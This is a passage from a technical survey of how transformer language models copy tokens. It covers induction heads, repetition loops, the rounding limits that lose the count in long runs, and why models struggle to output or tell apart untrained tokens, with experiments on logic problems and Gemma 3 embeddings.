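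The prefix-matching score measures the first property. If a string of 25 random tokens appears twice, token *i* of the second copy stands at position 25 + *i*, and the token that followed it the first time stands at position *i* + 1. The score is

average over *i* of the attention from position 25 + *i* to position *i* + 1

The induction score measures how much attention a head pays to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.03. A teaching page from the Bau Lab describes attention to the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which, taken literally, is wrong because it refers to the token before the earlier occurrence, not the one after it. The score does not measure copying, so a head can score highly without contributing to the prediction.

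Testing with random tokens rules out the possibility that the model is reciting a familiar phrase. But the tokens come from the model's own vocabulary, and training has already given nearly all of them good embeddings and unembeddings. Gemma 3's 99 unused tokens, for instance, are such a small part of its vocabulary that random draws would almost never include one. Olsson and colleagues write that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", and that induction heads can in some sense work outside the training distribution. Their test supports this for trained tokens in a new order, but not for untrained ones.

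Even for trained tokens, the claim appears too strong. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that language models can follow patterns made from random orderings of tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorised, but do so less well when the tokens are rarer. An ideal version of the circuit would work equally well for rare and common tokens.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They suggested that the same heads perform a "fuzzy" version of the rule, in which the earlier tokens only have to resemble the current ones. They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is causal evidence. For large models, they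 relied mainly on correlations, such as induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same point in training, and rated this evidence as medium. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablated the 1 per cent and 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in large, widely used models, and concluded that these heads are essential for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

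### How a narrow head can copy from a large vocabulary

Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 numbers per token, while the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. For 50,000 tokens, the copying table has 2.5 billion entries, all of which depend on what passes through the head's 64 numbers. The table's rank is therefore at most 64, so it cannot be the identity matrix. This leaves open how one head can copy any token.

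The diagonal entry only has to be the largest in each row, so the table does not have to be the identity matrix. Suppose the head reduces each token to a different code of 64 numbers, and every code has length 1. The dot product of a code with itself is then 1, and with any other code it is less than 1, so the diagonal entry is always the largest. This would be true even with two numbers per token. But if 50,000 of these two-number codes were evenly spaced around a circle, the dot product of neighbouring codes would be only about eight billionths less than 1, and rounding would erase the difference.

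With 64 numbers, there is much more room to keep the codes apart. Two random codes typically have a dot product of about 0.125, positive or negative, and the closest of 50,000 other tokens' codes has a dot product of roughly 0.5 with the right one. If the head multiplies its output by 20, softmax gives the right token more than 99 per cent of the probability. A narrow head could therefore in principle copy from a large vocabulary, provided its codes were about as well separated as random ones.

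Matching is easier than copying because the matched token only has to score higher than the other tokens in the context, whereas the copied token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Matching errors also matter less. If the head confuses "Kq" with a similar token when matching, it may still find a useful precedent, but if it confuses "Zv" with a similar token when copying, the model predicts the wrong token.

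Unlike random codes, real embeddings tend to be similar for words with similar uses, and Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. This makes tokens harder to separate, but the remaining dimensions at "Zv" can hold a compressed copy of "Kq" without overwriting "Zv". Several induction heads could also divide the copying, each contributing another 64 numbers.

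The circuit might instead use subtraction. If the previous-token head writes its copy with the sign reversed, the residual stream at "Zv" contains z − k. The stream at the second "Kq" already contains k, so adding z − k leaves z. This would replace the old token with the new one in a single step, but compression would have to preserve both tokens accurately enough for the two copies of k to cancel.

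The results of an informal experiment with a two-layer attention-only model, whose heads have only 32 dimensions, fit neither account well. The experiment measured how much more likely token B became after "A B … A" than after the same tokens in shuffled order. Almost every token tested as B became more likely, but some gained far more than others. Tokens with unembeddings close to B's also became more likely, by an amount roughly halfway between the gain for B and the gain for random tokens. This looks as if the heads encode B imprecisely. But the gain varied as much with the choice of A as with the choice of B, which is unexpected if copying B is the only step prone to error.

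Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, studied tasks where a model must infer a hidden rule from the prompt. They followed the training of transformers on a synthetic task and ran experiments on a variety of pretrained language models. They found that generalising beyond the training distribution went together with composing two attention layers. Their "common bridge representation hypothesis" is that early and late layers share a subspace, which lets later layers use the output of earlier ones. The two heads would then only need to share this subspace for the matching step, rather than preserve the whole embedding. The hypothesis does not determine how many tokens such a subspace can distinguish.

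Theorems about copying tend to avoid the problem of separating tokens in a large vocabulary. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that a two-layer transformer can copy any string up to a chosen length, but the width of their construction includes a term proportional to vocabulary size. How well real heads separate tens of thousands of tokens is still mostly an empirical question.

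### Copying whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identify a second kind of induction head that copies whole words rather than one token at a time. During training, these concept-level heads learn to attend to the ends of words that span several tokens. They work in parallel with the token-level heads and are responsible for tasks that depend on meaning, such as translating single words. Token-level heads are vital for tasks that can only be done verbatim, such as copying nonsense.

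When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly, so the meaning still reached the output without those heads. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the token-level and concept-level routes operate independently, and that concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general. If so, the standard test misses many of the relevant heads, because it uses strings of random tokens, which contain no words to copy.

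An invented word such as "blicket" has no established meaning, so a model probably has to copy it token by token. But if the text also contains "flicker", and the tokeniser gives both words the middle piece "ick", a head that matches only the current token cannot determine whether "et" or "er" comes next.

### Matching more than one token

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether induction heads can resolve this kind of ambiguity. In a simplified version of the task, the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" appear in random order. The token c comes before a in one chunk and before b in another, so the model must use what preceded c to predict the next token.

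The experiment used eight random tokens from the model's vocabulary, arranged in four fixed orders. Each order appeared eight times, shuffled among the others, in a sequence of 256 tokens. In a harder version with another level, four tokens formed four chunks, the chunks formed four larger units, and each unit appeared eight times in a sequence of 512 tokens. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context alone.

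Saanum and colleagues then set the output of every induction head they had identified to zero. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect, so the drop in accuracy probably did not come just from feeding zeros to later layers. The largest model's remaining accuracy suggests that it has another way to do part of the task, or that the selection missed some relevant heads.

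Induction heads in earlier layers attended to every token that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, whatever the context. Some in later layers learned, as the sequence went on, to attend only to successors from the right kind of chunk. To find out how, Saanum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. For several heads, the classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time on the simpler sequences.

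One of these "context matching heads", in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looked like an ordinary previous-token head. When the researchers ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it attended to the right chunk hardly more than to the others. The ablated head must have supplied more than the identity of the previous token. A chain of previous-token heads could supply this extra information, because after one layer each position holds information about the token before it, and after two layers it can also hold information about the token before that.

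The researchers also tried 16 ordinary sentences, each in two versions. One example mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and ends with "San". A late, adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended to both about equally.

Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether this circuit could learn abstract relations from a few examples. In the ABA sequence "bem zog bem", "tik lup tik", "ras fen", for example, the current token "fen" has not appeared before, so an induction head that matches tokens has no earlier occurrence to match. Other researchers have proposed a more abstract kind of head, the symbolic induction head, for such cases.

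### Why models fall into loops

A circuit that continues repeated sequences could also keep a model repeating itself when it should move on. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) investigated whether all repetition loops have the same cause. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters continue them, always choosing the most probable token. They report that 82 per cent of the sentences led to repetition. For each selected loop, they built a second prompt containing only the repeated sequence, twice in a row. Both prompts produced the same output, so they could compare how the model arrived at it in each case.

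In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the looping tokens were highly probable from the start after natural text. After the bare repeated sequence, the model's confidence started low and rose steeply over the next repetitions. Two heads promoted the looping tokens in both conditions, but after natural text they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when the context held enough repetition to copy. A third head promoted them only after natural text, and a fourth only after the bare sequence. It seems that something other than copying starts a loop in natural text, and copying then reinforces it.

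Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution by using a mapping they had trained to convert its output into token predictions. Their results show which heads promote repetition, but not whether the repetition would stop without those heads.

### Runs of a single token

The simplest loop is a run of one token, such as "the the the the". For a prefix-matching head, every "the" after the first is an equally good match, because "the" precedes each of them. However the head divides its attention among them, it still copies "the". It can therefore continue the run easily, but its output contains almost no information about how long the run is.

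Long runs can also disrupt a model. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, explain why some models, when asked to repeat one word, begin to produce unrelated text. They prove that if *k* fixed tokens precede *n* repetitions of one token, then as *n* grows, the model's representation of the last repetition approaches the one it would have for that token alone. If all attention scores are equal, the preceding tokens receive a share of

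*k* / (*k* + *n*)

Ten preceding tokens receive half the attention after ten repetitions, and 1 per cent after 990. The rest goes to the repetitions, which all contribute identical vectors to the average. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many current models use, rotates queries and keys according to position, but does not prevent this. It can shift attention among the repetitions, but the average of identical vectors is the same whatever their weights.

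In these models, the first token of a text is an "attention sink", which receives a large share of attention from later positions and seems to help the model write fluently. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer identifies this token indirectly. Its heads attend more to tokens that differ from the current one, and the first token has no other token to attend to. A "the" deep in a long run of repeated "the"s is in nearly the same situation, because almost every token it can attend to is identical to it. One or two "sink neurons" in an early layer then add very large values to its residual stream, as they do for the real first token, and later layers direct abnormally high attention to the run.

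Creating a false sink took 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 (7 billion parameters), 1,000 in LLaMA-2 (7 billion), 1,200 in Mistral (7 billion) and 4,000 in Llama 3 (8 billion). Setting the sink neurons to zero greatly reduced the large values for the repeated tokens and the real first token. Yona and colleagues also edited LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and Mistral so that only the real first token could activate the neuron. The edit prevented the divergence in their examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points.

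This explanation is incomplete. Some tokens in LLaMA-2 never produced a sink, no matter how often they were repeated, and the researchers found that the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to that model. All four models are old and small by current standards.

### How rounding loses the count

To copy 300 b's, a model must also stop after the right number. The diluted attention could in principle provide a count, since the share *k* / (*k* + *n*) shrinks with every repetition. But with ten preceding tokens, the share falls only from 0.01 to 0.00999 between 990 and 991 repetitions.

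Guo and colleagues prove that for some transformers, rounding removes the count entirely. Computing softmax involves adding up one term per position, and the computer rounds the sum at each step. With three significant digits, adding 1 repeatedly gives 998, 999, 1,000, and then 1,000 again, because 1,001 rounds back down. In any format with *p* bits, repeatedly adding the same number stops changing the sum after at most 2ᵖ steps. Once the states in one layer have become identical along the run, the sums in the next layer also stop changing. The effect is complete after a run of length

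Σ over layers (nₗ + 2ᵖ)

where nₗ is the distance at which the position signal in layer *l* stops varying. Beyond this length, one more repetition leaves the next-token scores exactly the same. If the model correctly produces the last b, it will therefore produce another b at the next step, and continue until it runs out of context. Making the network wider does not help.

The theorem covers transformers with no position encoding, and some whose only position signal is an adjustment to attention scores that becomes constant as distance grows. It does not cover RoPE. It also assumes that the sum is computed from left to right and rounded at every step. The bound is very loose, since 2ᵖ is 65,536 for a 16-bit format, but in bfloat16, a common format of that size, a sum that repeatedly adds 1 stalls at 256.

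Commercial models make similar errors. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 attempts for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but often overran or stopped early on strings with long runs of one letter. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 69 of its 250 attempts at strings made of a single letter, but never with random letters. Tokenisation complicates the comparison with the theorem, because an OpenAI tokeniser turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb". The errors resemble those the theorem predicts, but they do not show that rounding causes them.

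The researchers also trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Nine-tenths of the training strings contained repetition, so these models had already seen repeated letters. The table gives the percentage of strings near the maximum training length that the models copied perfectly, including the stop, averaged over three training runs.

| Position method | Random letters | Runs of about 100 | One letter only |
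|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi (penalty for distance) | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi (some heads see only nearby tokens) | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Sinusoidal (position added to the embedding) | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Rotated values | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The RoPE result of 25.7 varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 36.7. Even so, none of the five standard methods, including those the theorem doesn't cover, copies single-letter strings reliably.

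The last row is Guo and colleagues' design, which has two layers while the others have six. It applies the rotation to the values, so a head's output depends on the distance to the token it attends to. Heads in the first layer can attend to the marker at the start of the source or of the copy, and encode the distance to it as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Letter 300 has the remainders 0, 6, 3 and 1, and letter 301 has 1, 0, 4 and 2. Once the model has written letter 300, the second layer can attend to the source position whose remainders are one step ahead. The model then copies the token at that position, or stops if it is the end marker.

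No two distances below 5,005 leave the same four remainders when divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The trained models copied almost perfectly up to length 5,000, two and a half times their longest training strings. At 5,008, accuracy on random letters fell to 0.35 per cent, which is good evidence that the models were using the remainders. The method finds the next token by its position, without comparing tokens, so repetition cannot confuse it. Guo and colleagues have tested it only on copying letters, and it is not yet known how rotating the values would affect a language model whose other tasks depend on what those values represent.

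## Why models struggle to output new tokens and to tell them apart

The models in those copying experiments had output every letter many times in training. Copying is harder when a token never occurred in training, for two reasons. Training makes the model unlikely to output such a token, so it may fail to copy even a single one after finding the right place to copy from. Training also tends to make the vectors of all such tokens alike, so the model may confuse them when a prompt contains two or more.

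### Why copying does not carry over to a new token

The simplest task that requires a new output is to read one token and return it, which can be written as the template α → α. The training examples might be A → A, B → B and C → C, and the test D → D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, as the embedding dimension goes to infinity, a transformer with one attention layer, no MLP and tied embeddings makes no progress on D at the start of training.

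With only one token in the input, every head gives it an attention weight of 1, and the network reduces to a single matrix. Let W be the sum of the heads' value-output products and e_A the embedding of A, written as a row. Leaving out position, the score of token *k* when the input is A is

e_A W e_kᵀ

Gradient descent raises the score of A, given A, by adding a multiple of e_Aᵀe_A to W. The other training tokens contribute in the same way. If we ignore the random starting values and some much smaller terms, W soon looks like this:

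W ≈ c(e_Aᵀe_A + e_Bᵀe_B + e_Cᵀe_C)

The score of D, given D, is then

e_D W e_Dᵀ ≈ c[(e_D·e_A)² + (e_D·e_B)² + (e_D·e_C)²]

The squared dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions averages 1/*d*. D's score is therefore about 3c/*d*, compared with about c for A. With 512 dimensions, D's score is about 0.6 per cent of A's. The updates lie in the span of the training tokens' directions, and a new token's direction is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

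In experiments on this task, Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that performance on unseen tokens got worse as they increased the embedding dimension, which they call inverse scaling. Smaller embeddings also generally did better when the network only had to label αβα and αββ, so part of the harm from larger embeddings may have nothing to do with outputting tokens.

The same calculation suggests that the problem should go away when training tokens far outnumber dimensions. With *n* training tokens, D's score is about c*n*/*d*, and A's is only about c higher. If 12,800 training tokens share 128 dimensions, A scores roughly 101c and D roughly 100c, because so many random directions cover the space almost evenly. The theorem describes the opposite case, in which the vocabulary stays fixed while the number of dimensions grows. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 262,144 tokens in 1,152 dimensions, so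 if it failed to copy a new token, a shortage of directions probably wouldn't be the reason. However, real embeddings are not random, and the calculation covers only the beginning of training.

The proof also shows a small effect that raises the loss on D, at a rate proportional to 1/*m* for a vocabulary of *m* tokens. Each input includes a position vector, which is the same for every token. Training raises the scores that A, B and C receive in response to this shared vector and lowers the scores of all other tokens, including D. This effect is the simplest form of the learned bias against outputting new tokens, and adding dimensions or training tokens does not remove it.

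### Adding a multiple of the identity

Boix-Adserà and colleagues repair the network by adding one trainable number *b* to each head and replacing the value-output product W with W + *b*I. When the input is D, the added term gives token *k* the extra score

*b*(e_D·e_k)

which is about *b* for D itself and close to zero for every other token. All tokens share the same *b*, so each training example that raises it for the sake of A also helps D. If the heads' values of *b* add up to 10 and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, softmax gives D about 96 per cent of the probability, assuming that the rest of the network contributes nothing. The researchers prove that with this term the loss on an unseen token falls from the start of training, at a rate that does not vanish as the dimensions grow.

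In longer inputs, what *b*I copies depends on where the head attends. The head adds

*b* × Σ (attention to position *i*) × (vector at position *i*)

to the residual stream. In the ABA example, a head at "fen" that attends to "ras" would carry over the vector for "ras", even if "ras" were an untrained token. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also tested programs such as α="γ"; β="δ"; print(α), where the answer is whatever token replaces γ. Here a four-layer transformer with the modification needed less data to generalise to new tokens than one without it.

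*b*I differs from an ordinary skip connection, which passes on the vector at the current position without using attention. The network in the theorem has no skip connection. A standard transformer does, and it carries D's own vector to the output. With tied embeddings, that vector matches D's unembedding even before training. Returning the only token in the input should therefore be much easier for a standard transformer than for the network in the proof. The theorem is more relevant to copying from another position, which requires an attention head. The repair also depends on tied embeddings. If the unembedding is separate, nothing in particular makes a copy of D's embedding match D's unembedding, because training never brought the two together.

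### Pointing at the input

Pointer networks, an older remedy, avoid the output vectors altogether. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly introduced them in 2015 for problems whose answers consist of items from the input. The network scores each input position, applies softmax to the scores, and "points" to a position instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. It can therefore point to an item it has never produced before.

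Most text also contains words that do not appear in the input, so See, Liu and Manning combined pointing with ordinary prediction in 2017, in a network for summarising news articles. The probability of writing the word *w* is

P(*w*) = g × P_vocabulary(*w*) + (1 − g) × Σ (attention to each position that holds *w*)

The network computes g, a number between 0 and 1, at each step. If it puts 90 per cent of its attention on "ras" and sets g to 0.2, then "ras" has a probability of at least 0.72, even if the vocabulary part gives it zero. The network still has to learn from training examples which position to attend to and when to copy.

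Lazić and colleagues also add a block of eight heads, which they call copy attention, to an otherwise standard transformer to make it easier to copy tokens from the context. They found this was enough when a problem contained one untrained token but not when it contained several. They attribute the difference at least partly to what training does to the untrained tokens' vectors.

### Why the vectors might converge

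Lazić and colleagues prove a lemma about the unembeddings wᵢ and wⱼ of two tokens that are never the right answer. Let φ be the final vector at some position in the training text, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to token *i* there. Gradient descent has a learning rate η and a weight decay λ, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. One step changes wᵢ to

(1 − λη)wᵢ − η × average(pᵢφ)

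where the average runs over the training positions. Write g for the gap wⱼ − wᵢ. Subtracting one update from the other gives

new g = (1 − λη)g − η × average((pⱼ − pᵢ)φ)

The two probabilities differ only because the two scores differ, and the difference between the scores is φ·g. By the mean value theorem, pⱼ − pᵢ = p(φ·g) for some p between pᵢ and pⱼ. If no φ is longer than r, and p now stands for the largest such value over all positions, then

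length of new g ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × length of g

The gap shrinks whenever the factor in brackets is below 1, which requires r²p < λ. The model learns to give untrained tokens less and less probability, so this condition eventually holds, and from then on their vectors move closer together.

This would be slow with the settings the researchers used in their experiments, which were λ = 0.001, a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and vectors with 1,024 entries. If the entries of φ have a typical size of 1, r² is about 1,024. The condition then requires p to be below about one in a million, which a well-trained model could easily satisfy. But even if p is zero, each step shrinks the gap by only one part in ten million, so halving it takes about seven million steps. Training lasted 50,000 steps, which would reduce the gap by 0.5 per cent.

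The equation in the lemma's proof also shows that the condition on p is unnecessary at this learning rate, because the term with p cannot widen the gap. If token *j* has the higher score, it also has the higher probability, so training pushes it down harder and moves it closer to *i*. The gap might therefore shrink faster than λη alone implies. However, if p stayed at one in 10,000, roughly its starting value in the model with the largest vocabulary, halving the gap would still take at least 67,000 steps. In smaller vocabularies p starts higher, but it falls as the model learns which tokens never occur.

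The figure of seven million depends on how weight decay is implemented. The researchers trained with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, but did not specify how their version applies the decay. optimi's *Fully decoupled weight decay* describes a version that does not multiply λ by the learning rate. With that version and λ = 0.001, the gap would halve in about 700 steps at the peak learning rate.

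Weight decay of either kind cannot explain the collapse by itself. The researchers measure collapse by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If weight decay halves the length of both vectors, the distance between them also halves, but the angle, and therefore the cosine similarity, stays the same. They also observed collapse under AdamW with λ set to 0, which turns weight decay off.

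### A push that all untrained tokens share

The update for a single untrained token suggests another explanation, though this is an inference from the equations, not an experimental result. The term −η × average(pᵢφ) moves wᵢ away from the vectors the model typically produces. If the model gives all untrained tokens about the same probability, this term changes all their vectors in nearly the same way. The vectors can then point in increasingly similar directions while the distances between them hardly change.

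Suppose that the untrained vectors start out perpendicular and with length 1, and that the pushes add up to a shared vector of length L, perpendicular to all of them. The cosine similarity of any two is then

L² / (1 + L²)

If L is 3, the similarity is 0.9, but the distance between the two vectors has not changed.

Under ordinary gradient descent, the shared push would be too weak to achieve this. With p at one in 10,000 and a φ of length 32, each step moves the vector by about 0.0000003, or 0.016 over 50,000 steps. AdamW behaves differently because it divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. The rule in TensorFlow's *tff.learning.optimizers.build_adamw* is, apart from a correction for the first steps,

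change = −η × (average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε) + λ × weight)

where ε is a tiny constant. A gradient that keeps the same sign produces a step of about η, however small the gradient is. With η = 0.0001, a vector of 1,024 entries can move by 0.0032 per step and reach L = 3 in under 1,000 steps. The division also cancels most of the difference between an untrained token with a slightly higher probability and one with a slightly lower one. None of this requires weight decay, which fits the collapse at λ = 0.

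This estimate is an upper limit on the speed. If the gradient changes sign from batch to batch, much of the movement cancels, and once the probabilities are extremely small, ε dominates and the steps shrink. Even so, the shared push seems to account for more of the collapse than the lemma does. A simple test would be to subtract the average untrained vector from each untrained vector. The remainders should be nearly perpendicular to each other if the shared push is responsible, but close to zero if the vectors have truly converged.

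*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), an earlier paper, supports the idea. It reports that all untrained tokens receive similar updates away from the model's mean output vector, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. It uses this direction to find "under-trained" tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in training. It also suggests that the model may add a constant vector to its residual stream, in which case a single direction is enough to give strongly negative scores to every token that is never correct. The low scores of untrained tokens and the similarity of their vectors would then have the same cause.

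*MUTANT* (2025) applies the same method to language models with one billion parameters and tied embeddings. It adds dummy tokens that never occur in the training text, averages their vectors, and treats the tokens closest to this average as probably under-trained. This assumes that rare tokens drift in the same direction as tokens that never occur.

Gao and colleagues described the clustering of rare words in 2019, according to *Multilingual Pixel Representations for Translation and Effective Cross-lingual Transfer* (2023), which also finds it in the embeddings of a translation model. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traces it to one part of the gradient, which pushes a rare token's vector away from φ whenever a more common token is the right answer. Freezing only the rare tokens' vectors during training reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary.

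### Logic problems with new symbols

Lazić and colleagues test both difficulties with problems in propositional logic. Each problem has a list of facts, some rules of the form "if A and B then C", and a query, such as whether C is true. A, B and C are called predicates, and each problem has between 5 and 20 of them and up to 40 rules. The query is true in half of the problems. The model has to write out its reasoning before it answers yes or no. It lists the known facts, applies a rule, adds the new fact to the list, and repeats this until it has proved the query or no rule yields anything new.

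Writing out the reasoning is harder than labelling a pattern because the model has to output the predicates. In the main experiments, each predicate is a single token. The researchers train ten-layer models with 60 to 75 million parameters from scratch on a constant supply of new problems, with predicates drawn evenly from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600. Another 100 tokens are in the vocabulary but never appear in training. The models learn to predict only the reasoning and the answer, because results were worse in early trials where they also had to predict the randomly generated questions.

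Three tests of 2,048 problems each separate the two difficulties fairly well. One uses only familiar predicates, another makes only the query an untrained token, and the last uses untrained tokens for every predicate. If a model fails when only the query is untrained, it probably cannot output the new token, since there is no other untrained token to confuse it with. If it passes that test but fails when every predicate is untrained, it is more likely to be confusing the new tokens with one another.

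The researchers also compare four ways of treating the embeddings, which are tied to the unembeddings: training them as usual, freezing them at their random starting values, resetting them to new random values every 100 steps throughout training, and resetting them every 100 steps for only the first 10,000 steps. Resetting is known as active forgetting. All four versions do well on familiar predicates. The table summarises their performance on untrained ones.

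| Embeddings | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails with one or more new predicates | Handles a new query if training was diverse enough; fails when all predicates are new |
| Frozen | Generalises | Generalises more accurately, or from less diverse training |
| Reset throughout | Generalises if training was diverse enough | Generalises, with less need for diversity |
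| Reset for the first 10,000 steps | Loses the ability once the resets stop | Generalises, except with 150 training predicates |

When a new, untrained token appears in a rule, the standard model often replaces it with a familiar predicate in its written reasoning, and when the token appears among the facts, the model often leaves it out. Most of its errors are therefore true queries that it calls false. In one problem, "enchanting" is a fact, a rule states that "enchanting" implies the new token, and the new token is the query. The right answer is yes, in one step. The model instead wrote the rule as "if enchanting then perfect", derived "perfect" and then several other familiar adjectives, and answered no. This reasoning suggests that the model's problem is failing to write the token the rule requires. The yes-or-no answers alone might have suggested a broader problem, that it could not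 follow the rule.

Copy attention largely solves this for a single new token, but not always permanently. Early in training, the models with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 predicates all copied the new token into their reasoning. By the end, only the model with 9,600 still did. The other two still had their copying heads, so further training must have made them rely less on those heads or strengthened their tendency to avoid the token.

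When every predicate is new, copy attention fails no matter how diverse the training was. Freezing the embeddings fixes this. Random vectors that never move stay nearly perpendicular, so the fix supports the researchers' view that collapse is to blame. But freezing also makes it harder for the model to learn to avoid the untrained tokens. Training can push movable vectors in one direction that the model never produces, whereas the model has to avoid fixed, unrelated vectors separately. Freezing and resetting therefore affect both the model's ability to output new tokens and its ability to tell them apart, so their success does not show how much of the failure came from each difficulty.

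In the models with temporary resets, the untrained vectors collapse again after the resets stop, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the models with copy attention still generalise. The similarity makes the tokens harder, but not impossible, to distinguish. For the right one of 100 perpendicular vectors to get 99 per cent of a softmax, its score must be about 9.2 higher than each of the others, so the dot products must be multiplied by about 9.2. If the vectors have a similarity of 0.9, their scores differ by only a tenth as much, so the dot products must be multiplied by about 92. The researchers suggest that these models do attend sharply enough. The heads may instead have learned to ignore the direction that the untrained vectors share, which would have the same effect without such large scores.

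Either way, whether a model can use the vectors depends on both the angle between them and what the heads learned to do while the vectors were still distinct. Freezing or resetting only the predicates' embeddings worked less well than doing so for the whole vocabulary, which remains unexplained. The researchers expected the opposite, since the other tokens, such as "if" and "then", keep the same meaning in every problem.

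### The cost of frozen embeddings

Frozen random embeddings do little harm in logic problems, where the names of the predicates mean nothing, but in ordinary text a model benefits from giving "cat" and "kitten" related vectors. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers with 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers on C4, a large collection of web text, and the versions with frozen embeddings predicted the text considerably worse. They therefore regard freezing and constant resetting as unsatisfactory for general-purpose models. Copy attention, by contrast, slightly improved predictions, especially early in training and in the smaller models.

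### New words made of familiar tokens

Neither difficulty should arise for a word like "blicket", which is made of familiar pieces. Lazić and colleagues include a small preliminary study of this case. Their predicates are invented words of up to *n* letters, where *n* is between 2 and 5 and each letter is a token. They generate the words from the letter statistics of common English words, then train on half of them and test on the other half.

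The models generalised well to new words of the lengths they had trained on, but did worse on words just one letter longer. Models trained on words of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer words off at that length. A programmer who uses long variable names could run into the same problem because, as the researchers point out, mathematical datasets mostly use short names.

In some tests, the query began with the same letters as another predicate, as "abcde" and "abcdf" do. This reduced accuracy on the longer words for models trained on words of up to four or five letters. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' internal representations of the two words were becoming similar. With words of five or six letters, the models sometimes also repeated a set of predicates in a loop.

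### Gemma 3's unused tokens

To look for collapse in models that people actually use, Lazić and colleagues compared the embeddings of Gemma 3's 99 unused tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens, at all four model sizes. The table gives the mean cosine similarity within each group, for the models as first trained on text ("pretrained") and after further training to follow instructions ("tuned").

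| Parameters | Dimensions | Unused, pretrained | Unused, tuned | Ordinary, pretrained | Ordinary, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,152 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 3,840 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 5,376 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are far more alike than ordinary ones at every model size, but their similarity approaches that seen in the logic models only in the smallest model. If each vector consists of a shared part and an unrelated individual part, the cosine similarity is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. For unused tokens, that fraction is more than three-quarters in the 1-billion-parameter model and about a quarter in the largest. The larger models therefore keep most of what distinguishes the unused tokens, and may still be able to tell them apart.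 The models also differ in ways other than their number of dimensions, so this comparison cannot show whether dimensions are responsible for the difference in similarity.

Instruction tuning made the unused tokens slightly less similar to one another, which is unexpected if collapse continues for as long as a token goes unused. Some rare tokens became more similar. In the 1-billion-parameter model, many of these were fragments of web-page code or symbols from non-Latin scripts. The similarity of one pair of code fragments rose from −0.044 to 0.273. The researchers think it plausible that such tokens hardly occur in the tuning data, but they could not verify this. They doubt that the change does the model any real harm.

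They also tested whether collapse matters when a model is fine-tuned to use the unused tokens. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on logic problems with 80 predicates, represented by unused tokens, English adjectives, or single and repeated letters. The model reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 with unused tokens. Of the four training runs in each condition, those with letters were the most stable, perhaps because letters often serve as variable names in Gemma's training data.

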